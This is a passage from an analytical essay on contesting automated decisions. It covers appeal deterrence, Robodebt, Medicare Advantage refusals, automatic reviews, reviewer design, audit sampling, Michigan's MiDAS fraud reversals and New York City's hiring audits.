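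Whether the threat of a challenge changes a deployer's behaviour depends partly on what it costs to lose. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $300 scan. If nobody appeals, the insurer keeps $300. If the patient appeals and wins, the insurer pays the $300 that it owed anyway, plus any further cost of losing, such as staff time, a fine or bad publicity. Let *q* be the chance that an appeal corrects a wrong refusal. Wrong refusals cost the insurer money on average only if the further cost of losing is above

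$300 × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

This is $300 if appeals correct half of wrong refusals, $1,200 if they correct one in five (about the rate in the 2019 sample), and $29,700 if they correct one in 100. The same calculation affects how much it is worth spending to prevent accidental refusals, so it matters even if the insurer never refuses scans on purpose.

Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed amount per patient, which the HHS Office of Inspector General sees as a possible incentive to refuse care. The insurers reversed about 75% of appealed refusals from 2014 to 2016, and more than 80% of appealed prior authorisation refusals every year from 2019 to 2024. If losing an appeal were expensive, they would have had a strong reason to stop issuing refusals they could not defend. This is only indirect evidence against appeals deterring such refusals, because the figures leave out any refusals that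 insurers avoided for fear of an appeal.

Deterrence should work best when a deployer can't predict who will object, has to record its reasons at the time of the decision, and could lose far more than the value of one claim. A court ruling that applies to every similar case creates that risk, because a single challenger can threaten what the deployer saved on thousands of people who didn't object. The threat is much weaker if the deployer can settle with that challenger before the court rules.

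### How one correction can reach other people

Legal scholars and judges often expect challenges to improve later decisions as well. Kaminski and Urban, quoted in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), say that a right to contest automated decisions serves fairness partly by "enhancing predictability and consistency". According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), Gerard Brennan, a former Chief Justice of Australia, said that tribunals exist partly to improve the decisions officials make in the first place.

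Automation can make it easier to correct later cases, because one change to the software can apply to all of them. In the inspector general's sample, an insurer refused to pay $668 for a 74-year-old's radiation therapy because its system had misread the dates of an approval the insurer had already given. After the provider disputed the refusal, the insurer paid and said it had updated the system.

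However, updating the software doesn't repair earlier decisions unless the deployer also reopens them, as Michigan did with its automated fraud findings against unemployed people. Some faults also produce no useful complaint. Another insurer's system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physiotherapy provider, which made the provider seem out of network. The insurer discovered this only after the inspector general asked for the file, and it said the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

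Both insurers treated the fault as an accident and had little reason to defend it. A correction is less likely to spread when the mistake is a policy the deployer wants to keep.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a policy of this kind. The government introduced it in 2015 to recover alleged welfare overpayments. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by an Australian judge, explains that the system took a person's income from tax records, averaged it over the recorded period of employment, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

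This method fails when income varies. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She claims benefits in the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. If her tax record covers the whole year, her average income is $500 a fortnight, and the system wrongly records $500 of undeclared income for every fortnight she claimed.

The department then asked people to explain the difference. If someone didn't reply, it assumed an overpayment, created a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee". It could take the money from current benefits or a tax refund, or send debt collectors. Most appeal systems let a wrong decision stand if the person says nothing, but under Robodebt the department also used silence as a reason to make the decision.

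People who objected had a good chance of winning. Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal issued 431 decisions that questioned the use of income averaging. About 114 others accepted it. A Royal Commission (a public inquiry) found in 2023 that those 114 had not considered the relevant law, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt.

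These rulings did not stop the department from using averages for everyone else. The tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish the results. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which usually published its decisions, but it never did. It also failed to mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. In May 2018 its lawyers considered challenging another ruling. Kyrou quotes the advice against doing so, on the grounds that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews later admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme.

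The department also avoided a court ruling by giving one challenger what she wanted. She had brought a test case in the Federal Court, and officials chose to recalculate her debt from her actual income instead of letting the case go ahead, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). A former manager told the inquiry that the department still considered income averaging valid. Commissioner Catherine Holmes asked why, then, it had not defended the method in court.

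Appeal statistics would not have revealed the scale of the problem. The tribunal set aside welfare debt decisions in 960 of 2,699 appeals in the year to March 2017, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). The appeals included debts unrelated to Robodebt. Someone who saw only the 36% overturn rate might have concluded that most of the debts were sound, although a central method for calculating them was unlawful.

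Publicity did not stop the scheme quickly either. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced it would no longer create debts from averaged income alone, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a press release from the Prime Minister of Australia, whose government set up the inquiry, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. That is over 1,100 people for every tribunal decision that questioned averaging.

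Robodebt is strong evidence that individual victories don't always help other people, but it doesn't show that they never do. A court challenge helped end the scheme, and the department's efforts to avoid a public ruling suggest that it expected such a ruling to matter. The failure of individual victories to help others depended on private hearings, unpublished decisions and the department's ability to choose which cases went further.

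The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended publishing important first-tier rulings and considering a body to audit automated decisions. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Under the planned law, as Kyrou described it, the new tribunal would have to publish rulings with significant legal conclusions, and its president would have to warn ministers about systemic problems. A senior panel could also issue guidance that most other tribunal members would have to consider in similar cases. Kyrou thinks the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 if these rules had applied.

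A department could still concede a case before the panel ruled on it, and publication doesn't guarantee that officials will follow a ruling. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of old welfare debts using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal decision in August had cast doubt on its method. This time the department made its position public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four Australian agencies learned from the tribunal and found that most had no agency-wide system for improving their decisions afterwards. The agencies made particularly little use of settled cases.

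### Mistakes that nobody would appeal

People rarely report errors in their favour. This is a real problem, though Robodebt was a bad answer to it. The coverage calculation above leaves these errors out because it counts only wrong refusals.

They can be expensive. CMS, the agency that runs traditional Medicare, reports in *Skilled Nursing Facility Services* that the improper payment rate for inpatient care in skilled nursing facilities was 17.9% in the 2024 data, or about $5.6 billion. Insufficient documentation accounted for about three-quarters of this, so many of the patients may have been entitled to the care. But neither the patients who were treated nor the facilities that were paid had a reason to appeal.

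Organisations usually have their own reason to look for payments they made by mistake, so finding these errors depends less on someone objecting than finding wrongful refusals does. Before Robodebt, Australian officials reviewed the most suspicious files by hand and often asked the person or the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped that review and left people to disprove the debt.

Other harms are visible only when someone compares groups. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that in June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. A resident who appealed might learn why her insurer had refused her, but not that insurers refused nursing home residents nearly four times as often as other people. The difference doesn't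 prove that the refusals were wrong, since residents may already receive some of the care they need. The inspector general recommended that Medicare's managers find out why the rates differed.

Appeals can leave one group with more wrong decisions than another, even when the system made the same number of mistakes in both. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and everyone who appeals wins. If 30% of those refused appeal in the first group and 10% in the second, 700 people in the first group and 900 in the second still have a wrong decision.

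## Explanations and reviews that come without being asked for

A review that starts automatically would reduce the gap between those two groups. If the deployer reviewed every refusal and caught half of its mistakes, 500 of the 1,000 people wrongly refused in each group would still be wrongly refused, instead of 700 in one and 900 in the other. The outcome would depend on how good the reviewers were, not on who had the time or confidence to object.

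Several designs make the decision itself the trigger. They divide the work and the expense differently:

| Design | Who must act | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons with every refusal | The deployer | When it refuses someone | The deployer |
| Second look | Another of the deployer's employees | Before the refusal takes effect | The deployer, and applicants who wait longer |
| Medicare Advantage's automatic referral | The insurer sends the case, and an outside reviewer decides it | After the insurer upholds a refusal on appeal | Medicare hires the reviewer, and the insurer prepares the file |
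| California's Senate Bill 294 (proposed) | The insurer reconsiders, then sends the case to an outside reviewer | Reconsideration starts with the refusal, and referral follows if the insurer upholds it or misses its deadline | Insurers, through fees |
| Rules for reviewers | The deployer's own reviewers | While they decide each case | The deployer, in staff time |

### Reasons with every refusal

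When a refusal comes with reasons, people don't need to know that they could have asked for them. Several of the laws described earlier already work this way. In the United States, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to give specific reasons for refusing prior authorisation since 1 January 2026, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. When software makes the decision, adding reasons should take little extra work, because the deployer already has the inputs and the result.

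The main objection to giving reasons unasked is that most recipients do nothing with them. Platforms in the EU must send a statement of reasons for nearly every post they remove, yet Facebook users complained about only 9.5% of removals in the first half of 2025. That figure doesn't show how many people read the statement, and some of those who did may have found it convincing. American credit notices are just as hard to judge from dispute rates. About 4% of consumers with credit dispute something in their reports each year, but most of them may never have been refused credit.

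An appeal rate that stays low can also hide an improvement. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Without reasons, 50 people appeal, 10 of whom were wrongly refused. With reasons, 50 people still appeal, but 40 of them were wrongly refused, and fewer people with sound refusals appeal because they can see that they would lose. The appeal rate is 5% in both cases, but the share of wrongly refused people who appeal rises from 10% to 40%. To find out whether its explanations work, the lender would have to check a sample of refusals itself and see how many of the wrongly refused people had appealed.

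The content of the letter matters more than its length. "Insufficient income" gives the applicant little to check, while "We used a monthly income of 1,200 euros, from your March payslip" lets her spot a mistake without knowing anything about the model. A vague letter might even discourage her from objecting, as the shopping platform's extra sentence did. However clear the letter is, she still has to object herself, so it helps least when she has no time or fears the consequences.

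### Whether full explanations could harm customers

Economists have raised a different objection, which is that explanations could hurt the customers who receive them. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled two competing firms that sell a product run by AI, such as a loan. Leaving out a constant, a customer's satisfaction with a firm is

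*θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)*d*

Here *q* is the product's quality, *θ* is how much the customer cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The last term is the customer's annoyance at a poor explanation, which depends on how badly the firm's style of explanation suits them (*d*), how much a bad fit bothers people (*t*) and how much of the decision the firm explains (*ξ*, from 0 to 1). One firm might list the factors behind a decision while the other describes what would have changed it, so each appeals to different customers.

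When both firms explain everything, *ξ* is 1 and the last term disappears. Customers no longer have a reason to prefer one firm's explanations, so the firms compete harder on price. In the case where customers choose mainly by explanation and the firms' styles differ as much as possible, the equations imply that each firm charges *t*(1 − *ξ*). Suppose *t* is $100, the firms share 1,000 customers equally, and each spends $1,000 on quality and has no other costs:

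| Share of the decision explained | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 | $4,000 |
| 98% | $2 | $0 |
| 100% | $0 | −$1,000 |

If the law required full explanations, both firms would leave the market and customers would lose the product. If it required 90%, customers would keep the product and get most of the explanation.

The 2022 paper compared rules by the combined gains of firms and customers. In the version published in *Marketing Science*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025) counted only customers' gains and found that flexible rules did better than either full explanations or no rules. Davis adds in a university press release, *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, that customers may prefer less than full explanations because firms then have a reason to offer better products.

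These results depend heavily on the 2022 model's assumption that every customer buys from one of the two firms. The paper uses a rejected loan application to illustrate what an explanation is, but nobody in the model goes without a loan, so it leaves out the harm to a person like OQ, who wanted a loan and didn't get one.

Explanations in the model also serve only to please customers. They can't reveal a wrong income figure, support an appeal or lead a firm to fix its software, because Mohammadi and colleagues treat quality as separate from explanation. If explanations exposed mistakes, requiring more of them could raise quality, and the harm might shrink or disappear. The price war can also only happen between competitors, so the argument doesn't apply to a benefits agency, which has none.

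Other assumptions in the model also favor explanation: firms can explain for free, and nobody uses an explanation to copy or cheat a firm's decision model. Dropping these assumptions would strengthen the case against a strict rule.

Even if its assumptions hold, the model is an argument only against requiring *full* explanations. In the 2022 paper's model, making some level of explanation compulsory generally left society better off, or at least no worse off. The paper's examples are explaining two of eight factors (a low level) and six of eight (a high level). A law that makes lenders give their main reasons requires a partial explanation, which the model mostly supports.

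### A second look before the refusal takes effect

A second look makes the deployer search for mistakes before they can do harm. *Organization determinations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, already requires a doctor or another qualified health professional to review a case before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary.

The requirement has not prevented all wrong refusals. It already applied in June 2019, and 13.3% of the refused requests in the inspector general's sample from that month met Medicare's coverage rules. Nobody knows how many more wrong refusals there would have been without it. A second employee who works for the same insurer and sees the same file may well repeat the first one's mistake.

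How the two reviewers work together could make a difference. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. In the other, both assess the case without knowing each other's view. The first version is cheaper, but the second reviewer may defer to the first reviewer instead of the algorithm.

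Employers will object to the expense. It depends on how many mistakes there are to find:

cost per corrected refusal = cost of one review ÷ (share of refusals that are wrong × share of those that the reviewer catches)

If a review costs $50 and the reviewer catches half of the wrong refusals, each correction costs $1,000 when 10% of refusals are wrong and $10,000 when only 1% are. Reviewing every refusal of a $112 walker would be poor value, while reviewing every refusal of a course of cancer treatment could easily be worth the money. A deployer can keep the total cost down by reviewing only refusals that would do serious harm.

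Adding a person can also make a process look better than it is. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to judge hypothetical ways for a city to detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with an algorithm was more capable and better-intentioned than the algorithm alone. They were judging descriptions, so they could have trusted a reviewer who never caught a mistake just as much.

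### Medicare's automatic referral

Medicare Advantage patients who lose their first appeal get a second review without having to ask for it. The Code of Federal Regulations gives them the right to "an automatic reconsidered determination" by an independent body under contract to CMS, the Medicare agency. The insurer must send the case file along with its decision. The reviewer then has 72 hours to decide an urgent case, 30 days for most other requests for treatment and 60 days for a dispute over payment, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. The reviewer must give specific reasons "in understandable language".

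The referral is automatic only after somebody has made a first appeal, so the great majority of refusals never reach an outside reviewer.

Patients rarely win at this stage. The outside reviewer received 165,000 cases in 2022 and overturned the insurer's decision in 3.0% of them, down from 7.1% in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. The rate was highest for emergency room visits, at 6.3%, and lowest for medical equipment, at 1.7%. Over the same period, the number of cases rose from 3.1 to 5.6 for every 1,000 members. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.22 successful cases per 1,000 members in 2016 and 0.17 in 2022, so an increase in weak cases can't explain the whole decline in the overturn rate.

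The low success rate could mean that the rule works. CMS counts the outside reviewer's rulings in insurers' star ratings, which affect their bonuses. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests that an insurer may reverse a refusal itself rather than risk having the outside reviewer do so. In that case, the rule mainly benefits patients at the first appeal, and the outside reviewer sees only the refusals that the insurer is confident it can defend. This would help explain why insurers reverse a larger share of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage than in marketplace plans, although the programmes differ in other ways.

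A less favourable explanation is that the reviewer depends too much on the insurer. The hospital lobby group FAH (2024) points out that the insurer supplies both the written explanation and the entire case file. If the insurer never obtained a scan that supports the patient, the reviewer may uphold the refusal without knowing the scan exists. Letting the patient's doctor see the file and add to it would reduce this risk but would bring back some of the work that automatic referral saves.

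Sending every refusal to an outside reviewer would take much more work. Insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, about 25 times the reviewer's caseload in 2022. The contractor Maximus took from 1987 until about 2022 to make its first two million decisions.

### California's attempt to start with the refusal

A Californian whose insurer refuses treatment can ask for an independent medical review only after filing a complaint with the insurer and waiting up to 30 days, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2023). California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 294* (2024) would have started both the complaint and the independent review automatically for people up to age 26 who needed treatment for mental health or substance use. Except in urgent cases, the insurer would still have had time to reconsider first.

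Under the bill, the refusal would have counted as a complaint from the patient, submitted the same day. If the insurer upheld the refusal or missed its deadline, it would have had 24 hours to send the case to the state's independent review system. Cases involving an imminent and serious threat to health would have gone there immediately. Patients could have withdrawn at any point and still complained later.

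The patient or a representative would still have had to sign an application releasing the medical records that outside reviewers need. If nobody completed the form within 30 days of a reminder, the state could have closed the case. But the bill required the insurer to help with the form, and the state to publish how many cases it closed. An automatic review of a loan refusal would avoid this problem if the deployer already held all the evidence needed.

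Supporters of the bill could point out that by about 2021, independent reviewers were overturning 79% of the decisions about young people's mental health that reached them, more than double the share in 2017. Families had pursued those cases through two stages, so the cases were probably stronger than average. The rate would almost certainly have fallen under an automatic system, but that would not have meant the system was failing. Suppose insurers refuse 1,000 young people, 200 of them wrongly. If 100 families request a review and 79 win, the overturn rate is 79%. If reviewers examine all 1,000 cases and correct 150, the rate falls to 15%, but 71 more people get their treatment.

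The extra reviews would have raised insurers' costs, and insurers might have passed these on through higher premiums. Children Now's *SB 294 Will Improve Access to Needed Mental Health Care* (2024), a rebuttal from the bill's sponsor, replies that families, county health services and taxpayers already pay when wrongful refusals force young people to seek care elsewhere. How much the reviews would save them depends on how many of the unchallenged refusals are wrong, and the 79% figure doesn't measure that. The bill produced no results that could settle the matter, because a committee held it on 15 August 2024, according to the California Legislature's record, and it did not become law.

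### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Automatic reviews help only if the reviewers are willing to disagree with the system. The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were making decisions alone wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This is design advice, not a legal interpretation, but it is a good reason to have rules for reviewers even when a human formally makes the decision.

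The simplest rule would require reviewers to record their reasons for accepting an output as well as for rejecting one. Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one, and British immigration officials reportedly face a similar imbalance. The EDPS suggests that reviewers might have to explain why they reject an output but does not suggest the same for accepting one, so following its advice alone would recreate the imbalance.

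If a deployer asks reviewers for reasons whether they accept or override an output, accepting a wrong one no longer saves them any writing. Reviewers might just type "agree with score" every time, so the form could ask for one fact from the file, other than the score, that supports the decision. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 decisions would take a little over eight hours, which is a modest amount of time for a bank but a lot for a job centre with five-minute interviews.

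Even if following an algorithm and departing from it require the same paperwork, the two choices aren't equally safe for the reviewer. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review of research for France's data protection authority (the CNIL), Barot (2024) notes that a person who follows an algorithm may be able to blame it for a mistake, while someone who departs from it takes responsibility alone. To make the choices equally safe, the employer would also have to judge both kinds of mistake by the same standard.

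### Judging before seeing the output

Barot compares five ways of combining a person's judgement with a system's:

| Arrangement | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System first | The reviewer sees a recommendation, then accepts or changes it | The recommendation can anchor the reviewer |
| Alerts only | The reviewer looks only at cases that the system flags | Nobody looks at a case that the system wrongly passes |
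| Reviewer first | The reviewer forms a view, then sees the system's | The reviewer may be reluctant to change their mind |
| Sorting algorithm | Another algorithm sends each case to the reviewer or the system | The sorting needs human oversight too |
| Separate decisions | The reviewer and the system decide independently, and a third person settles disagreements | Every disagreement takes up another person's time |

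Barot favours "reviewer first" and "separate decisions" because both let people form their own judgement. In one study she discusses, doctors received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, and bad advice made their diagnoses worse under either label. Barot suggests that the advice may have influenced them because they had not reached a view beforehand, rather than because they deferred to machines. The experiment did not test this directly, but her explanation is consistent with the earlier evidence that people use AI more appropriately when they judge first.

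Suppose a reviewer and a system separately decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, each gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 180 cases, which go to a third person. In another 10 cases both will be wrong, and nobody will notice. Their disagreements therefore expose 90 of the system's 100 mistakes. In practice the number would be lower, because they will share some mistakes. For example, if a bank's records overstate an applicant's debts, the loan officer and the software will probably both refuse her.

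The main drawback is the time reviewers need to assess every case from the beginning. A deployer could limit the method to serious refusals or to a random share of cases. Some reviewers will also defend their first answer even when the system is right. Barot expects the method to work best when reviewers don't already hold a firm opinion.

### Planted mistakes

An employer can plant some wrong outputs to find out which reviewers are careful, since acceptance rates don't show this. Security staff who X-ray luggage already work with such a system, called Threat Image Projection. The software adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments, and the screeners get immediate feedback on whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the idea for other kinds of oversight, to keep people alert when real errors are rare.

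Planted cases would quickly distinguish the two imaginary reviewers who each accepted 98% of outputs. Given 50 planted mistakes each, the careful one would catch about 20 and the random one about one. Smaller differences would take more cases to detect, because a score of 20 out of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Fake cases are harder to build for a benefits office than for an X-ray machine, because a reviewer who doubts a claim may want to phone the claimant, and a fictional claimant can't answer. The office could instead use old cases whose correct outcome it knows, or change the system's output on a real case and restore the original before the decision takes effect. Old cases are safer, because failing to restore the original output would harm a real person.

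Planted mistakes also show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. People in Beck's annotation trial caught far more misspelled figures than figures that broke a printed rule, so a test full of misspellings would have greatly overstated how well they caught errors in general. Reviewers who know about the tests might reject sound outputs to be safe, so the employer needs to count needless rejections as well.

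The choice of mistakes also matters because reviewers may favour their employer. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank could check its own staff for this bias by planting equal numbers of wrongful approvals, which cost the bank money, and wrongful refusals, which mainly hurt the applicant. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 wrongful approvals but only 20 of 50 wrongful refusals, telling them to be more sceptical of the software in general would not be enough.

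## Checking decisions in bulk

Planted mistakes test whether reviewers catch invented errors. To learn how many real errors get through, an auditor has to re-examine real decisions, including those that nobody challenged. The auditor can check a sample of cases, and the people affected don't have to complain or even know about the decision.

### How many files to check

An auditor can estimate a system's error rate by drawing decisions at random and working out which were wrong. The number of files needed is

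*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

Here *p* is the error rate the auditor expects and *e* is the margin of error. The 1.96 sets the confidence level, so that about 95% of samples give an estimate within the margin. For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the sum is

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 files

The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions. A lender needs to review 1,825 files whether it made one million decisions or ten million, though an agency that made only 10,000 would need to review about 1,540. At $50 a file, 1,825 reviews cost about $91,000, which is a lot for a small lender but very little for a national benefits agency.

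An auditor looking for wrongful refusals should sample only refusals. If 5% of a lender's decisions are refusals, a sample of 1,825 from all its decisions will contain only about 91 refusals, and the margin of error for refusals will be about 4.5 points. A separate sample of approvals would find errors in the applicant's favour, which appeals almost never expose.

Comparing groups takes many more files, because chance affects each group's estimate separately:

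| What the auditor wants to know, if error rates are around 5% | Files needed |
|---|---|
| The overall rate, within one point | 1,825 |
| The overall rate, within half a point | About 7,300 |
| The difference between two groups, within one point | About 3,650 from each group |
| Whether one group's rate is 6% and the other's 5%, with an 80% chance of detecting the gap | About 8,200 from each group |

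The number in the last row is larger than the one above it because an audit with a one-point margin of error would miss a real one-point gap about half the time.

Small groups make this harder. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of everyone would need about 182,500 files to include 3,650 of its members. Sampling each group separately solves the problem, provided the deployer knows which group each applicant belongs to.

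Comparing refusal rates between groups takes much less work than comparing error rates, because a computer can count every refusal without anyone reading a file. However, a gap in refusal rates alone doesn't prove that any refusal was wrong.

### Who decides that a file is wrong

The arithmetic works only if auditors recognise wrong decisions. If 10% of decisions are wrong and auditors miss half of the errors, the estimated error rate will be about 5%, and a bigger sample will make that estimate look more precise without correcting it.

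Auditors, like other reviewers, can defer to a system, so they too should decide each case before seeing the original result. Having two auditors separately decide some of the same cases would also show how often competent people disagree about the right answer.

The deployer's own staff know the rules best but may prefer to find few errors. An outside body has less reason to be lenient but needs access to the files and enough expertise to understand them.

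An auditor can check whether the data about OQ were correct and whether the lender followed its own rules and the law, but not whether she would have repaid a loan she never received. Even if she would have repaid it, that alone would not make SCHUFA's score wrong, because a score is only a probability.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan is a rare example of a government re-examining tens of thousands of automated decisions that few people had appealed. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) flagged suspected fraud in unemployment benefit claims and in many cases found claimants guilty without human review. The state ended these fully automated decisions in August 2015.

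The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Between October 2013 and August 2015, 4,955 fraud cases went through appeals. In another 62,784, the person received a penalty and did not appeal. The agency re-examined all of these:

| Who made the original finding | Unappealed cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
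|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both kinds together | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The totals match the 70% and "about 44,000" in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher figure, 93%, that January, from an earlier stage when the state had reviewed 22,427 of the computer's findings.

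About 7% of the cases had gone to appeal. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about 10% of the mistaken fraud findings.

In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so the penalty was wrong but the overpayment was real. In other cases the overpayment was doubtful too. The agency had averaged the quarterly wages that employers reported, a method similar to Robodebt's, and later found that the person had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. Averaged wages contributed to 72% of the reversals among the first 14,454 part-staffed cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

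The agency judged its own work, so these percentages are not an independent measure. It had reasons to protect its earlier decisions but was also under political pressure to correct mistakes, and it is hard to know which mattered more.

The results suggest that whether people appeal is a poor guide to whether they have a good case. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions they reviewed, compared with a 70% reversal rate for fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The comparison is rough because the judges' figure covers all kinds of dispute, not only fraud.

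The agency later withdrew 44% of the findings that an investigator had handled, a poor record for human review. It withdrew a larger share of the findings the computer made alone, although the investigators may have received different kinds of case.

A very small audit could have exposed the problem years earlier. If the agency had re-examined a random sample of 100 of the computer's findings, it would probably have found between 78 and 92 mistakes, enough to justify switching the system off. But repaying everyone else required going through the remaining cases, as the state had to do when it refunded more than $20.8 million.

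### Reopening similar cases

Michigan's review depended on outside pressure. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested the first inquiry. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency extended it in January 2017 to findings in which staff had taken part, after Levin raised concerns about them (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). The agency also settled a lawsuit over the computer's findings the following month.

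With a legal duty to reopen similar cases, such reviews would depend less on a persistent politician. Once an appeal, audit or court had established an error, the deployer would have to search for other errors with the same cause and correct them. Guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes close to this. Under it, financial firms that discover a recurring problem should consider compensating customers who have not complained.

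Finding everyone affected by a mistake is easy when one rule or data source caused it and the deployer kept good records, as with the insurer that used the wrong taxpayer number. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) notes that auditors generally need logs to trace the factors behind a decision. Without logs, a deployer might know that its software had misread some payslips but not whose. The search is also harder when a model learned a bad pattern from its training data, because there may be no single faulty step to look for. The deployer might have to run every case that might be affected through a corrected model.

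A duty to reopen similar cases after losing one could backfire in two ways. A deployer facing 10,000 reopened cases would have a strong reason to settle the first one quietly, as Australian officials did with a Robodebt challenger. The duty would therefore have to cover settlements and voluntary corrections as well as rulings. Reopening cases could also reveal overpayments, leaving people worse off because someone else appealed. Lawmakers could prevent this by barring deployers from using the review to reclaim money from people who had not been dishonest.

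Organisations that represent many people can complain when no individual does. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf. It also lets EU countries allow such bodies to complain without anyone's authorisation, which matters most for people who don't know that a decision affected them. The organisation still has to find out about an automated system before it can complain, and it has the resources to pursue only a few cases, so it may choose those that attract publicity over those that harm the most people.

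### What a regulator should ask to see

Some audits examine the model instead of individual files. A credit model can combine hundreds of variables, more than a regulator can readily understand, and the lender may want to keep the details secret. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats this as a game between a regulator and a lender with different aims.

The regulator sees only a simple explanation, meaning how the lender's scores vary with a few chosen variables, and it sets limits on that explanation. The lender then chooses the most accurate model that stays within the limits. In the basic version of the game, the result is

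final score = the visible part, as the regulator wants it + the rest, as the lender wants it

The same reasoning applies to hiring, one of the paper's examples. Suppose a hiring manager's software takes 8 points off an applicant's score for an employment gap, and 30% of women but only 10% of men have such a gap. On average, the penalty lowers women's scores by 1.6 points more than men's. An auditor could reduce that difference to 0.4 by limiting the penalty to 2 points, but only if they can see how the software treats gaps, not just how it treats university degrees.

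The choice of variables therefore matters. Many explanation tools select the variables that best summarise a model's overall behaviour, which might be applicants' degrees. Blattner and colleagues prove that, in their model, the regulator does better by choosing the variables most closely related to its disagreement with the lender. If the regulator is worried about average differences between groups, those are the variables that best predict which group someone belongs to.

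A test of the idea used about 300,000 credit records with 518 variables. Without regulation, the simulated lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than applicants from ethnic or racial minorities. Limits on a general explanation cut the gap to 0.9 points, and limits on a targeted one nearly eliminated it. Forcing the lender to use a simple, fully transparent model reduced the gap by only one point and made its predictions considerably worse.

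On this evidence, a regulator should ask well-targeted questions about complex models rather than ban them. Under the theory, the exception is when the disagreement between regulator and lender is harder to describe than the regulator's own ideal model.

The lender in this game wants accurate predictions and always explains its decisions truthfully. A real lender that knew which variables the regulator would inspect might hide an unfair penalty by shifting it to other variables. The regulator must also know what to look for. If it chose variables to expose racial differences, it could miss a fault that harms disabled people, whereas an auditor reading random files might notice that fault without having suspected it. Equal approval rates also don't show that a bank decided each person's case correctly.

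### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use covered hiring software to have an independent auditor test it each year for differences by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law doesn't require an employer that discovers a disparity to do anything further, although other discrimination laws still apply.

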